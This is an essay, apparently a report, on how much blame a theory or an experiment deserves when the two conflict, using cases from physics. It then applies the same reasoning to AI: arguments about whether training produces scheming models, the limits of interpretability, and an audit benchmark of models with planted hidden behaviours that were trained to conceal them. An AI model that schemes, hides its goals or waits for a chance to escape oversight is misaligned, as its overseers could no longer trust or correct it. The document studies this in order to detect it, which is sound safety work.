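The weak force causes beta decay. Physicists knew it could take five mathematical forms, including scalar, vector, tensor and axial vector, and hoped one combination would cover every weak decay. By early 1957, evidence from muon decay pointed to vector and axial vector, but evidence from beta decay pointed to scalar and tensor. George Sudarshan, a graduate student at Rochester, and his supervisor Robert Marshak concluded that the only possible universal law combined vector and axial vector, which physicists now write as V-A. Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann at Caltech reached the same conclusion that summer.

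The main obstacle was an experiment on helium-6 by Brice Rustad and Stanley Ruby. They measured a coefficient that describes how the directions of the electron and the neutrino are related when this nucleus decays. It should be +1/3 if the force is tensor and −1/3 if it is axial vector. They found 0.33 ± 0.08, which matched the tensor prediction. Gell-Mann and a colleague, Arthur Rosenfeld, had already discussed the vector and axial vector idea in a review article as the "last stand" of a universal law. In the Web of Stories interview *The Last Stand of the Universal Fermi Interaction*, Gell-Mann recalled that they had explained which experiments would have to be wrong for the idea to be right.

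Sudarshan and Marshak named four such experiments and wrote that all of them "should be redone". They added that if any of the four stood, physicists would have to abandon the universal law or one of two assumptions about neutrinos, as they recall in *Origin of the Universal V-A theory* (1994). Feynman and Gell-Mann acknowledged in the abstract of their 1958 paper, reprinted in *Theory of the Fermi Interaction* (1969), that the theory conflicts with the helium result and with the rarity of pion decays that produce an electron. In the body of the paper, they suggested that the helium experiment was wrong. They also called a further check "very desirable", in a passage that Hadjiivanov (2018) quotes in *Neutrino, parity violaton, V-A*.

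Experimenters repeated all four within about a year and a half.

| Experiment | Result that conflicted with V-A | Result after the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in helium-6 decay | 0.33 ± 0.08 | −0.39 ± 0.02 |
| Share of pions that decay to an electron | Below 1 in 10,000 | 0.93 ± 0.37 in 10,000 |
| Spin of the electron from muon decay | Wrong sign | Sign and size as predicted |
| Asymmetry in the decay of polarised neutrons | Did not fit | Lower, and consistent with V-A |

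The helium experiment had a definite fault. To measure the angle between the electron and the recoiling nucleus, Rustad and Ruby had to know where in the gas each decay happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Articulation of Theory*, Chien-Shiung Wu and Arthur Schwarzschild calculated how the gas would spread through the apparatus and built a physical model of it. They found that about 12 per cent of the helium lay outside the region Rustad and Ruby had assumed.

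Dorling's formulas would have given the theorists little support in 1957. A tensor force predicted the helium result exactly, so rival theories could explain it without assuming the measurement was wrong. Suppose a physicist gave each of the four contrary experiments a 70 per cent chance of being sound, treated them as independent, and thought that rival theories could explain all four. Each result would multiply the odds on V-A by 0.3, so the four together would reduce those odds by a factor of about 120. She would have needed prior odds of more than 120 to 1 to still think V-A more likely than not.

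But the theorists had more than the theory to rely on, because beta-decay experiments also contradicted one another. At a conference in April 1957, physicists passed on rumours that the decay of argon-35 pointed to a vector force, not a scalar one. Marshak did not present the theory there, because the latest results seemed to favour a combination of vector and tensor, which no universal law could accommodate. He and Sudarshan finished their paper in July, after Felix Boehm told them that his measurement on scandium-46 had ruled out that combination.

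Lakatos would have approved of the theory because it made a definite prediction for each experiment. Mayo would have told physicists not to blame the helium experiment until someone had found a fault in it. Both views lead to what Sudarshan and Marshak asked for, repeating the experiments and accepting the results. Feynman and Gell-Mann went further by suggesting, before anyone had found the stray gas, that the helium experiment was wrong. They were right, but the case better supports using confidence in a theory to decide which measurements to check than using it to reject them. If physicists recheck only the unwelcome results, they may stop looking for errors too soon, as Einstein and de Haas did. Wu and Schwarzschild's work is convincing because anyone could confirm where the gas was, whatever they thought of V-A.

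### Does the verdict depend on having a rival?

Fast electrons are harder to deflect than slow ones, as if they had become heavier. Max Abraham, a physicist at Göttingen, explained this by treating the electron as a rigid charged sphere whose mass comes entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Hendrik Lorentz supposed that a moving electron flattens in its direction of motion. Einstein's theory of relativity gave the same formula as Lorentz's for a different reason. If β is the electron's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and m₀ its mass at rest, the mass that resists sideways deflection is

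Einstein and Lorentz: m = m₀ / √(1 − β²)

Abraham: m = m₀ × (3 / 4β²) × [((1 + β²) / 2β) × ln((1 + β) / (1 − β)) − 1]

For an electron moving at half the speed of light, the Lorentz-Einstein theory gives a transverse mass of 1.15 times the rest mass and Abraham's theory gives 1.12, a difference of only 3 per cent. At nine tenths of the speed of light, they give 2.29 and 1.82.

Walter Kaufmann experimented with fast electrons from radium. He sent them through electric and magnetic fields that pushed them in perpendicular directions, so that electrons of different speeds traced a curve on a photographic plate. His first results, from 1901 to 1903, showed that an electron's mass increases with speed and agreed with Abraham's theory. He then improved the experiment to distinguish between the theories, and announced in 1905 and 1906 that it ruled out Lorentz's and Einstein's. Lorentz wrote to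 Henri Poincaré that he would have to give up his hypothesis.

Max Planck reanalysed the data in 1906. He agreed that they were closer to Abraham's curve, but thought that neither theory fitted well enough to settle the matter. In 1907 he suggested that rays from the radium might have ionised the air left in the apparatus and disturbed the electric field.

Einstein responded in a review article the same year. He conceded that the deviations from his theory were systematic and larger than Kaufmann's stated errors, and that Planck's calculation had confirmed Kaufmann's. He said only a wider range of observations could show whether the cause was an unnoticed error or a mistake in the foundations of relativity. He also admitted that Abraham's and Alfred Bucherer's theories fitted the data much better. But he thought neither was likely to be true, because their assumptions about the shape of a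 moving electron did not come from a theory that covered a wide range of phenomena.

Dorling allowed scientists to dismiss a refutation if no plausible rival could readily explain the result. Kaufmann's results did not meet that condition, because Abraham's theory had explained them from the start. Suppose a physicist gave relativity (T) and the soundness of Kaufmann's experiment (A) a probability of 0.7 each.

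| Rival share, r | T after Kaufmann's result | A after Kaufmann's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50, as in the lunar case | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The physicist would have blamed the experiment if there had been no serious rival, but with Abraham's theory available she should have blamed the theory and the experiment equally. Einstein could have objected that r was less than 1, since he thought the known rivals improbable and might have expected some unknown theory to replace his own if it failed. But to get r down to 1/50, he would have had to give Abraham, Bucherer and everyone else who could explain the curve only 2 per cent of his belief in relativity's rivals, which is far less than "not likely" implies. He could also have stayed confident by starting at 0.95, since relativity would then have ended at 0.85 even with r at 1, but this shows only that someone nearly certain of relativity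 could remain fairly certain of it.

Einstein's reason for discounting his rivals resembles both Lakatos's demand that a change fit a programme's plan and Duhem's good sense. But Abraham was ahead in 1906 by Lakatos's main test, because an experiment had apparently confirmed a distinctive prediction of his theory. Lakatos would have let Einstein continue as long as he admitted this, and Einstein did. Mayo would have agreed with Einstein's request for more data, since nobody had tested whether the electric field in Kaufmann's apparatus was uniform.

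The later measurements took longer to settle the question than textbooks often suggest. In 1908 Bucherer ran an experiment that favoured Einstein's formula over his own theory. Charles-Eugène Guye and Charles Lavanchy confirmed the formula more precisely in 1915, for electrons at up to about half the speed of light. In 1938 Charles Zahn and Arthur Spees showed that Bucherer's method could not separate the theories as well as people had thought. An experiment by Marguerite Rogers and her colleagues in 1940 was accurate to about 1 per cent and clearly favoured Einstein, but by then physicists had long accepted relativity for other reasons.

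A rival theory changes how much an anomaly should count, and Abraham's theory gave physicists in 1906 good reason to doubt relativity. Einstein did not ignore Kaufmann's results, and doing so would have been unreasonable even though relativity turned out to be right.

### Must blame be assigned at once?

The W boson is one of the particles that carry the weak force. The standard model, physicists' accepted theory of particles and forces, lets them calculate its mass from other quantities they have measured precisely. In April 2022 the CDF collaboration, from the Tevatron collider near Chicago, announced the most precise measurement of the mass so far, which was far above the calculated value. Two years later the CMS collaboration at CERN reported a measurement of almost the same precision in *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024).

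| | W boson mass (MeV) |
|---|---|
| Standard prediction | 80,353 ± 6 |
| CDF, 2022 | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 |
| CMS, 2024 | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 |

CDF's value is about seven standard errors above the prediction, while CMS's is less than one. If their errors are independent, the two values differ by more than five standard errors.

Neither group could measure the mass directly, because the W boson decays into a charged particle, such as a muon, and a neutrino, which escapes undetected. As Bozzi and Schott (2025) explain in *Status of the W boson mass*, physicists simulate the momentum of the charged particle for many assumed masses and choose the mass that best fits the data. The simulation relies on auxiliary assumptions about how the detector responds, how W bosons move when they form, and how quarks move inside the colliding protons, which affects the motion of the W bosons.

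Two days after CDF's announcement, the physicist Tommaso Dorigo (2022) answered "No" to the question in his title, *Is The CDF W Mass Measurement A Nail In The SM Coffin?* This was a reasonable bet, given the standard model's record and the lower values that other experiments had found. But nobody had identified a fault in CDF's work. The group had checked its calibration by measuring the mass of the Z boson, a related particle, and its result of 91,192.0 ± 7.5 MeV agreed with the accepted value of 91,187.6 MeV from an earlier collider.

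Anyone who followed Mayo in 2022 would have said that the evidence did not yet show whether the standard prediction or CDF's measurement was at fault. A Bayesian has to divide the blame immediately, but can do so without deciding which is wrong. Suppose a physicist gave the prediction and the measurement independent probabilities of 0.8, and thought the result equally likely under every combination it did not rule out. Both probabilities would fall to 0.44. These equal probabilities also express her uncertainty about which is wrong, but they go further than Mayo would because they determine what odds she should accept.

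CMS's result then distinguishes between them. Suppose she gives CMS an 80 per cent chance of being sound, and a 10 per cent chance of landing this close to the prediction if it is unsound. If the prediction is right, the probability of CMS's result is about 0.82. If CDF is right, CMS must be unsound and have landed near the prediction by chance, which has a probability of 0.02. If both are wrong, suppose the probability is 0.1. The probability of the standard prediction then rises to 0.95, and that of CDF's measurement falls to 0.02. These figures are invented, but any similar ones would show why it was worth waiting for another experiment instead of arguing about the starting probabilities.

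CMS also used blind analysis. Until the work was complete, its physicists worked with a mass that a computer had shifted by a random amount of up to 500 MeV in either direction. They also measured the Z boson's mass using only one of the two muons from its decay, treating the other as if it had escaped like a neutrino, and got the right answer. But CDF had also passed a Z boson check, so passing one does not guarantee a correct W mass.

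By 2026 most physicists averaging measurements of the W boson's mass had left CDF out. The review *Electroweak precision tests* (2025) did so partly because CMS had matched CDF's precision and agreed with the earlier average. In *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data*, Fischer, Haller and colleagues (2026) use the May 2026 average of the other experiments, 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV. They put CDF's value at 80,432 ± 16 MeV after adjusting it to the description of the proton that the other experiments use. The two values now differ by almost four standard errors. The measurements agree very well without CDF, with a p-value of 0.97, but including it produces a disagreement so large that it would arise by chance only about six times in ten thousand.

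Those p-values compare the measurements with one another, not with the standard prediction, so they give a better reason for setting CDF aside than its conflict with theory does. They still do not show what went wrong. Experiments also conflict on the W boson's width, but there Fischer and colleagues keep all the measurements and enlarge the uncertainty by a factor of 1.7. Doing the same for the mass would give a higher and less certain average.

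Other theorists have kept CDF's value. *Radiative corrections to the S, T, U parameters* (2025) retains it because dropping it would leave little or no room for departures from the standard model. That is an acceptable reason to explore what would follow if CDF were right, but it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence that CDF is right. It would be equally mistaken to drop the value only because it conflicts with the standard model.

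A better approach is to look for the assumption that might be causing the conflict. The LHCb collaboration at CERN has tried a method that measures how often W bosons produce muons of each momentum before using a model to obtain their mass. According to *Electroweak physics and long-lived particles at LHCb* (2026), physicists can then update the model without redoing the rest of the analysis. LHCb's first attempt used two weeks of data from 2017 and was meant only to show that the method works.

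The W boson case therefore supports Mayo's advice to wait, at least when a new experiment is on the way. In 2026 it is reasonable to think CDF's value is very probably wrong, even though nobody has explained it.

### Is the prediction itself secure?

Physicists knew what the theory predicted in the conflicts discussed so far, but for the muon's magnetism their prediction was wrong, or at least much less certain than they thought. A muon behaves like a tiny magnet and wobbles in a magnetic field. Its magnetic strength, g, would be exactly 2 if it were alone in empty space, but particles that briefly appear around it make g slightly larger. Physicists express the difference as a = (g − 2) / 2. Unknown particles would also contribute to a, so a mismatch between its measured value and the standard model's prediction could reveal them.

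The Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group of theorists, published an agreed prediction in 2020 and revised it in 2025. The Fermilab laboratory announced its final measurement a few days after the revision.

| | a, in units of 10⁻¹¹ | Fermilab minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fermilab, final result | 116,592,071 ± 15 | |
| 2020 prediction | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 261 ± 46 |
| 2025 prediction | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 38 ± 64 |

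The final measurement would have been an anomaly of 5.7 standard errors under the 2020 prediction, but it differs from the 2025 prediction by only 0.6 standard errors. The new prediction's larger uncertainty accounts for only part of this change. If the theorists had kept the old value and changed only the uncertainty, the gap would still have been about four standard errors.

Almost all of the revision came from one part of the prediction, the effect of particles made of quarks. Theorists cannot calculate this effect with the usual methods of approximation. For the 2020 prediction, they inferred it from experiments that counted how often colliding electrons and positrons produce such particles. For the 2025 prediction, they used computer simulations that calculate it directly from the theory of quarks, on a grid of points in space and time. They stopped using the collision data because results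 from CMD-3, a new experiment in Novosibirsk, conflicted with the earlier ones.

So the conflict between theory and experiment was partly a conflict between two sets of experiments. In this report's terms, T is the standard model and A includes the collision data. Duhem's advice to list everything a prediction depends on would have helped here, because a physicist who treated the 2020 figure as simply what the standard model predicts would have overlooked the weakest assumption. There was also a warning in April 2021, when a group called BMW published a simulation on the day Fermilab announced its first result. The simulation gave a higher prediction, which disagreed much less with the measurement.

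A Bayesian who knew of the BMW result should have lowered the probability of A, which would have shifted blame away from the standard model. Mayo would have said that nobody could blame the standard model until A had passed severe tests, which it had not while the two methods of calculation disagreed. Lakatos would have compared the explanations by what else they predicted. New particles should appear in other experiments, while a mistake in the quark calculation should show up when other groups repeat it. The accounts conflict little here, as long as scientists remember that the calculation may be wrong.

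The revision has moved the anomaly from the muon to the collision experiments. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) reports that the older calculations still seem valid and that physicists do not know why the new ones disagree with them.

The same data also enter the prediction of the W boson's mass but affect it far less. Fischer and colleagues calculate that relying on CMD-3 for the part in dispute would lower that prediction by only 1.6 MeV, while the prediction and CDF's value differ by about 80 MeV. A doubtful assumption can therefore undermine one prediction while barely changing another, so scientists need to work out how strongly each prediction depends on it.

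An earlier mistake of this kind had contributed to the trouble over V-A. In 1952 Marshak and Albert Petschek analysed the electrons from a radioactive form of bismuth and concluded that beta decay must involve tensor and pseudoscalar forces. They warned that an error of 0.1 per cent in one correction could change a key term by up to 25 per cent, but other physicists relied on the conclusion. *The V-A theory of weak interactions and its acceptance* (1990) notes that a leading review in 1953 concluded that the law must combine scalar, tensor and pseudoscalar forces, the opposite of what Marshak proposed four years later.

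### How the choice of cases misleads

V-A and relativity both survived the experiments that contradicted them, and the standard model seems to be surviving CDF's measurement of the W boson mass and the muon g-2 measurements. These cases don't show that trusting the theory usually works. Historians and physicists tell the story of V-A because the theorists were bold and turned out to be right. If experimenters had confirmed the helium result, few people would remember Sudarshan and Marshak's request to repeat it.

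Selective coverage by historians can greatly inflate the apparent success rate. Suppose theorists distrust the data in a hundred conflicts and are right in thirty. If historians write about twenty of the thirty successes and only two of the seventy failures, their readers will see a success rate of 91 per cent (twenty cases out of twenty-two) instead of the true rate of 30 per cent.

Cases where trust in theory failed are easy to find. Wolfgang Pauli, whose confidence in the conservation of energy had led him to propose the neutrino, was just as confident in the conservation of parity, the principle that the weak force treats left and right alike. It had worked well for thirty years. On 17 January 1957 Pauli wrote to a colleague that he was ready to bet "a very large sum" on it. Four days later he received three experimental papers showing that he was wrong. Hadjiivanov adds that physicists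 could have discovered this around 1930, from experiments by Richard Cox and Carl Chase. Parity failed even though it had a far longer record of success at the start of 1957 than V-A would have that autumn.

Pauli's case does not show that trusting theory usually fails, because it was chosen as an example of failure. To estimate how often trusting theory works, someone would have to list conflicts before knowing how they ended, for example every published result in a given field and decade that differed from the accepted prediction by more than four standard errors. They would then have to follow each conflict until physicists had explained it, and count conflicts with well-established theories separately from conflicts with new ones. On such a list, CDF's measurement of the W boson's mass would still be unresolved.

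## Selection arguments and interpretability evidence: what each one assumes

AI developers can work out what goals a model has in two ways. In a selection argument, they infer which goals the model probably has from what its training process rewards or favours. Interpretability evidence comes from examining or altering the model's internal computation. The two can conflict, as the V-A theory and the helium experiment did, and both depend on auxiliary assumptions that researchers dispute.

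### How training shapes a model

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which developers set by gradient descent. They score the model's output on examples, calculate whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have improved the score, and adjust all the parameters accordingly. A large training run may repeat this more than a million times. Developers first train the model to predict text, then reward it for answers people rate highly.

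Nobody writes a goal into a model's parameters. The model's score depends only on what it does in training, so two models that act identically there get the same score even if they would act differently elsewhere. In 2023 Langosco and colleagues reported training an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) points out that moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training rounds fixed the problem.

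More varied training can correct a model that has picked up the wrong goal by accident, but it may not correct one that is behaving well on purpose. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls a model a schemer if it understands how developers are training it and tries to get high reward in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. Carlsmith describes four kinds of model that would do so:

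- A "training saint" wants the gold coins.
- A model with a misgeneralised goal wants something that went along with the coins in training, such as round gold objects.
- A reward seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something beyond the episode, such as as many paperclips as possible over all time. It collects coins because it expects this to help it gain the power to make paperclips later.

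Developers who watched only the training could not tell these models apart.

### The counting argument

Carlsmith sets out a simple argument for expecting the schemer:

1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. It has to want the coins, the reward or something closely tied to them.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because whatever it wants, it will collect coins as a means to that end.
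3. So more of the possible high-reward models are schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, gradient descent will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it. Its last step assumes that training is equally likely to produce any individual model, but gradient descent may favour one class of models over another. He compares this to guessing what Bob ate for dinner in a town that has only Chinese and Mexican restaurants, with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob is equally likely to choose any restaurant, there is a 91 per cent chance that he ate Chinese food. But he may choose a cuisine first, and if we don't know which he prefers, 50 per cent is also a reasonable answer.

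Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version. A model could become a schemer in many ways and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think that training avoids all of them. He admits that this is unprincipled. His overall estimate of the probability of scheming was about 25 per cent, for a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has been trained in the usual ways.

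In his summary, Carlsmith says that counting also supports most of the other arguments for expecting schemers. One is that once a model understands its situation, gradient descent will move it to the nearest goal that earns full reward. People expect that goal to be a scheming one largely because they think scheming goals are so common that one is bound to be nearby.

Even if scheming goals vastly outnumber other goals, training may not produce a schemer. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, which would make the odds on a schemer 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 if training chose at random. If each step of gradient descent halved those odds, a hundred steps, a tiny fraction of a run of a million, would make the two outcomes equally likely. Ten more would make a non-schemer about a thousand times as likely as a schemer. But the odds would fall this way only if the steps favoured non-schemers,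 and schemers may score just as well. Much therefore depends on whether scheming lowers a model's score in training.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope point out that the logic of the counting argument also implies that gradient descent should nearly always produce a network that overfits, which everyone knows is false. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything outside the training set, so there are far more ways to overfit than to generalise.

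Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of possible functions from problems to answers has more than 430 million digits. Training on 992 problems rules out every function that gets one of those wrong, but the number that remain still has more than 430 million digits. A function chosen at random from these would get about one in 20,000 new problems right, whereas real networks learn to add.

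Tom Goldstein and colleagues found that networks can represent the bad functions. They rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples, and got networks that were almost perfect on the training data but scored less than 53 per cent on new data, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary gradient descent produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent. The bad networks often had similar parameters to this one, but ordinary training did not produce them.

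Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one describes the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a straight line drawn across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle has no definite value until one specifies how to pick the line. It is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

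Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has a goal separate from the rest of its workings. They think models learn many habits suited to different contexts, and that people describe some of these habits as pursuing a goal. On this view, it makes little sense to describe training as selecting one goal from a vast list. Carlsmith disagrees, because at least some human behaviour seems to come from goals that people represent to themselves, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. This disagreement also matters for interpretability, since researchers who look for a goal inside a model assume it has one in some recognisable form.

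Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at 0.1 per cent or less.

### What should be counted?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had used a counting argument himself, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, meaning complete lists of inputs and outputs, when they should have counted the programs or parameter settings that produce them. Many different programs compute the same simple function, because a short program leaves room for code that does nothing.

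Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit. If a rule that fits all the training examples takes 20 bits to write down, the chance of getting it is 1 in 2²⁰, whatever the later bits are. A program that memorises the examples must spell them all out, which might take 100 bits. It can treat new examples in an enormous number of ways, but the combined probability of all these ways is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The simple rule is far more likely, so by counting this way we correctly predict that networks will generalise.

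Hubinger has therefore answered the charge that every counting argument predicts overfitting. But he has not shown that more parameter settings produce schemers than non-schemers, and that claim could easily be false. Real networks do not get their parameters from coin tosses, and Hubinger agrees that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to do the count properly.

Carlsmith accepts that hazy counting would once have led him to take overfitting seriously, and thinks this would have been reasonable before anyone had seen the evidence. Suppose we learn that Bob went golfing in a town with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses. Counting would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but we learn little from that about where he had dinner. Carlsmith thinks Belrose and Pope would have a stronger case if they could name a property that networks which generalise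 have and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but a schemer might also be simple.

A schemer would also pass the usual test for overfitting, because it would do as well on new coin-collecting levels as on old ones. The success of ordinary networks on new examples is therefore only weak evidence against scheming. The networks in Belrose and Pope's examples could not have schemed, since a network that adds four-digit numbers does not represent the fact that it is being trained. Belrose and Pope have shown that, even if most possible networks are schemers, we cannot infer that training will produce one without knowing how training selects among networks. That leaves much less support for putting the probability of scheming at a figure like 25 per cent, but it does not justify 0.1 per cent either.

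*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a similar position in the discussion below the post. Its author notes that most possible DNA sequences that would build something as intelligent as a mouse would give it no legs, yet legs are common because evolution selected for them. The author still thinks a count is some evidence, but that it should carry less weight the less closely it reflects how developers train models.

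### The assumptions behind the prediction

If T is the claim that training of the usual kind will tend to produce schemers, a researcher who wants to predict anything about a particular model needs at least these auxiliary assumptions:

- The model pursues goals coherently, understands that it is in training, and cares about what happens after the episode.
- Scheming would be a good strategy for a wide range of goals.
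- The researcher has counted the right things, and scheming goals are still more common.
- Gradient descent does not favour non-schemers strongly enough to outweigh the count.

The first assumption depends partly on whether a model acquires a long-term goal before it understands training. A model that wants paperclips in the distant future but does not yet understand training has no reason to collect coins, so gradient descent will push against its goal whenever that goal lowers its reward. Carlsmith thinks developers could use this period to train long-term goals out of a model.

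On the usual account of why scheming would benefit a model, the model behaves well so that training will not change its goals. But training keeps adjusting the model's parameters even when it already behaves well, and this may change its goals anyway. Carlsmith also mentions Katja Grace's objection that once a model is scheming, it behaves the same way whatever its ultimate goal is, so nothing in training would stop that goal from drifting.

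The main argument that gradient descent favours schemers is that they can have simpler goals, which take fewer parameters to store. The main argument against this is that schemers have to do extra reasoning to work out that good behaviour will serve their goal and to keep checking whether the time has come to stop. Carlsmith makes a rough comparison of the two effects. If a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1 per cent of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, avoiding one such concept saves at most a millionth of its parameters. If the model can take 10,000 steps of computation for each input and the extra reasoning takes ten, that reasoning uses a thousandth of its computation. As a proportion of what the model has available, the extra computation looks a thousand times as large as the saving in parameters.

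Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, and nobody knows how much reward a model gains from a spare parameter or loses with a step of computation. But it suggests that developers could make scheming a greater disadvantage in training by giving models less time to think, or by making it harder for them to tell a real chance of escape from a trap.

Belrose and Pope give two more reasons to think that gradient descent works against schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They also argue that scheming needs long chains of reasoning, which are hard to fit into a network that behaves like a collection of shallower ones. The second argument is weaker for models that reason at length in writing before they answer, though developers can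 at least read that reasoning.

### How researchers look inside a model

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word it processes. Researchers can record all the activations, but finding out what they mean is difficult.

One method is to collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish them. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information that separates honest answers from dishonest ones.

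A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labelled examples, to rebuild the activations from a large set of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers or another AI model then name a feature based on the text that activates it most strongly.

Researchers can also change the activations and see what the model does. To make a steering vector, they subtract the activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set. They then add the difference to the model's activations as it writes an answer. Or they can switch off part of the network. If the model's behaviour changes as they predicted, they have some evidence that the part they altered affects that behaviour.

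To get from such results to a statement like "the model is planning to deceive us", researchers need what Lakatos called an interpretative theory. Here, that theory is the assumption that the model uses a labelled internal pattern for what the label names. This assumption can be wrong with any of the three methods. A probe may pick up information that the model carries but never uses, a feature may have a misleading name, and a steering vector may push the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

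*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of a misleading name. A neuron is a small unit inside a layer that adds a fixed pattern to the model's running computation, in an amount that depends on how active it is. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds "John" when the topic is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it is the Gospel writer John. An automated description of the text that activates this neuron does not mention John, so anyone relying on it would know when the neuron was active but not what it did.

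A sparse autoencoder may also find features that look meaningful but come from patterns in the text rather than from anything the network has learned. Researchers can guard against this error by applying the same method to a network with random parameters. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still reflect patterns in the text. For example, the same word always enters the network as the same list of numbers.

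Suppose people find 60 per cent of the feature labels convincing for a trained model and 50 per cent for a random one. A convincing label then multiplies the odds that a feature reflects something the model learned by only about 1.2. If people found only 2 per cent of the random model's labels convincing, it would multiply those odds by 30. A large difference between the two models would show that the feature probably came from training, but not that the model uses it.

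Despite these problems, looking inside a model can reveal things that its answers don't show. Developers sometimes train a model to forget hazardous knowledge and then check that it can no longer answer the relevant questions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that had undergone several kinds of "unlearning" of cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

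### Auditing models with planted behaviours

The best way to calibrate these methods is to try them on a model known to be hiding something. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and planted each in two ways. In one, the model trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. In the other, it trained on 40,000 invented documents describing a model called PRISM-4 that behaved this way, and was then told in its instructions that it was PRISM-4.

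At first the models often disclosed their planted behaviours when asked directly, so the team trained them not to. It trained some models on example answers that revealed nothing. It trained the others on examples of disclosures marked as bad as well, and these models disclosed their behaviours less often. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging disclosure produced 56 models.

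The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not told what the team had planted. It questioned each model and then made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if a third model judged any of them correct. The team ran this test 16 times for each model and each set of tools, so every figure in this table is an average over 896 runs.

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
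|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in many versions | 58.0% |
| Requests for the model to write the user's next message, in many versions | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words for the model's answer, in many versions | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools do not use the model's internals. In each case, an auxiliary AI wrote a wide range of prompts for the investigator to learn from. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

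Tools that use the model's activations helped mainly with the easiest targets, which were models trained on documents and trained less strongly against confessing. For these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, while continuing raw text reached 86.6 per cent. The tools made almost no difference with models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any kind of model.

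This is a poor result for sparse autoencoders, but it does not show that they missed the behaviours. The team recorded activations on 50 general questions, and a secret loyalty may leave no trace when the questions don't mention the country concerned. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the investigator, which sometimes neglected the tool, could not separate its useful output from noise, or failed to work out what the evidence meant. The low score therefore measures a tool, a set of questions and an investigator together. Any of the three could be at fault, and, as Duhem argued about failed predictions in physics, the result alone does not show which.

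Steering with the honesty vector lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. The team had calculated the vector from pairs of honest and dishonest responses, so a natural expectation was that adding it would make a model more willing to reveal its secret. Perhaps the vector has little to do with whether a model keeps a secret, or perhaps steering made the answers worse. In either case, the vector's label did not help anyone predict its effect.

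The miss rate, m, was 64.5 per cent with ordinary chat and 42 per cent with the best tool. The benchmark does not give a false alarm rate, f, because every model in it had a hidden, planted behaviour and the investigator knew this. An investigator that must make ten predictions will make ten even about a model with no planted behaviour. To measure f, the team would have to include such models and let the investigator report that it had found nothing.

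The miss rates also depend heavily on how the team planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents were much easier to audit, and earlier research had found that simple interpretability methods can recover some of their training text. A tool may therefore be detecting traces of the documents, and a goal that arose in ordinary training would not leave such traces. Most of the planted behaviours are also not much like scheming. A model that flatters people does so openly, so the investigator could often spot it in a normal conversation. A schemer would behave well until it had a real opportunity, so audits could miss it considerably more often.

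### Neurons or features?

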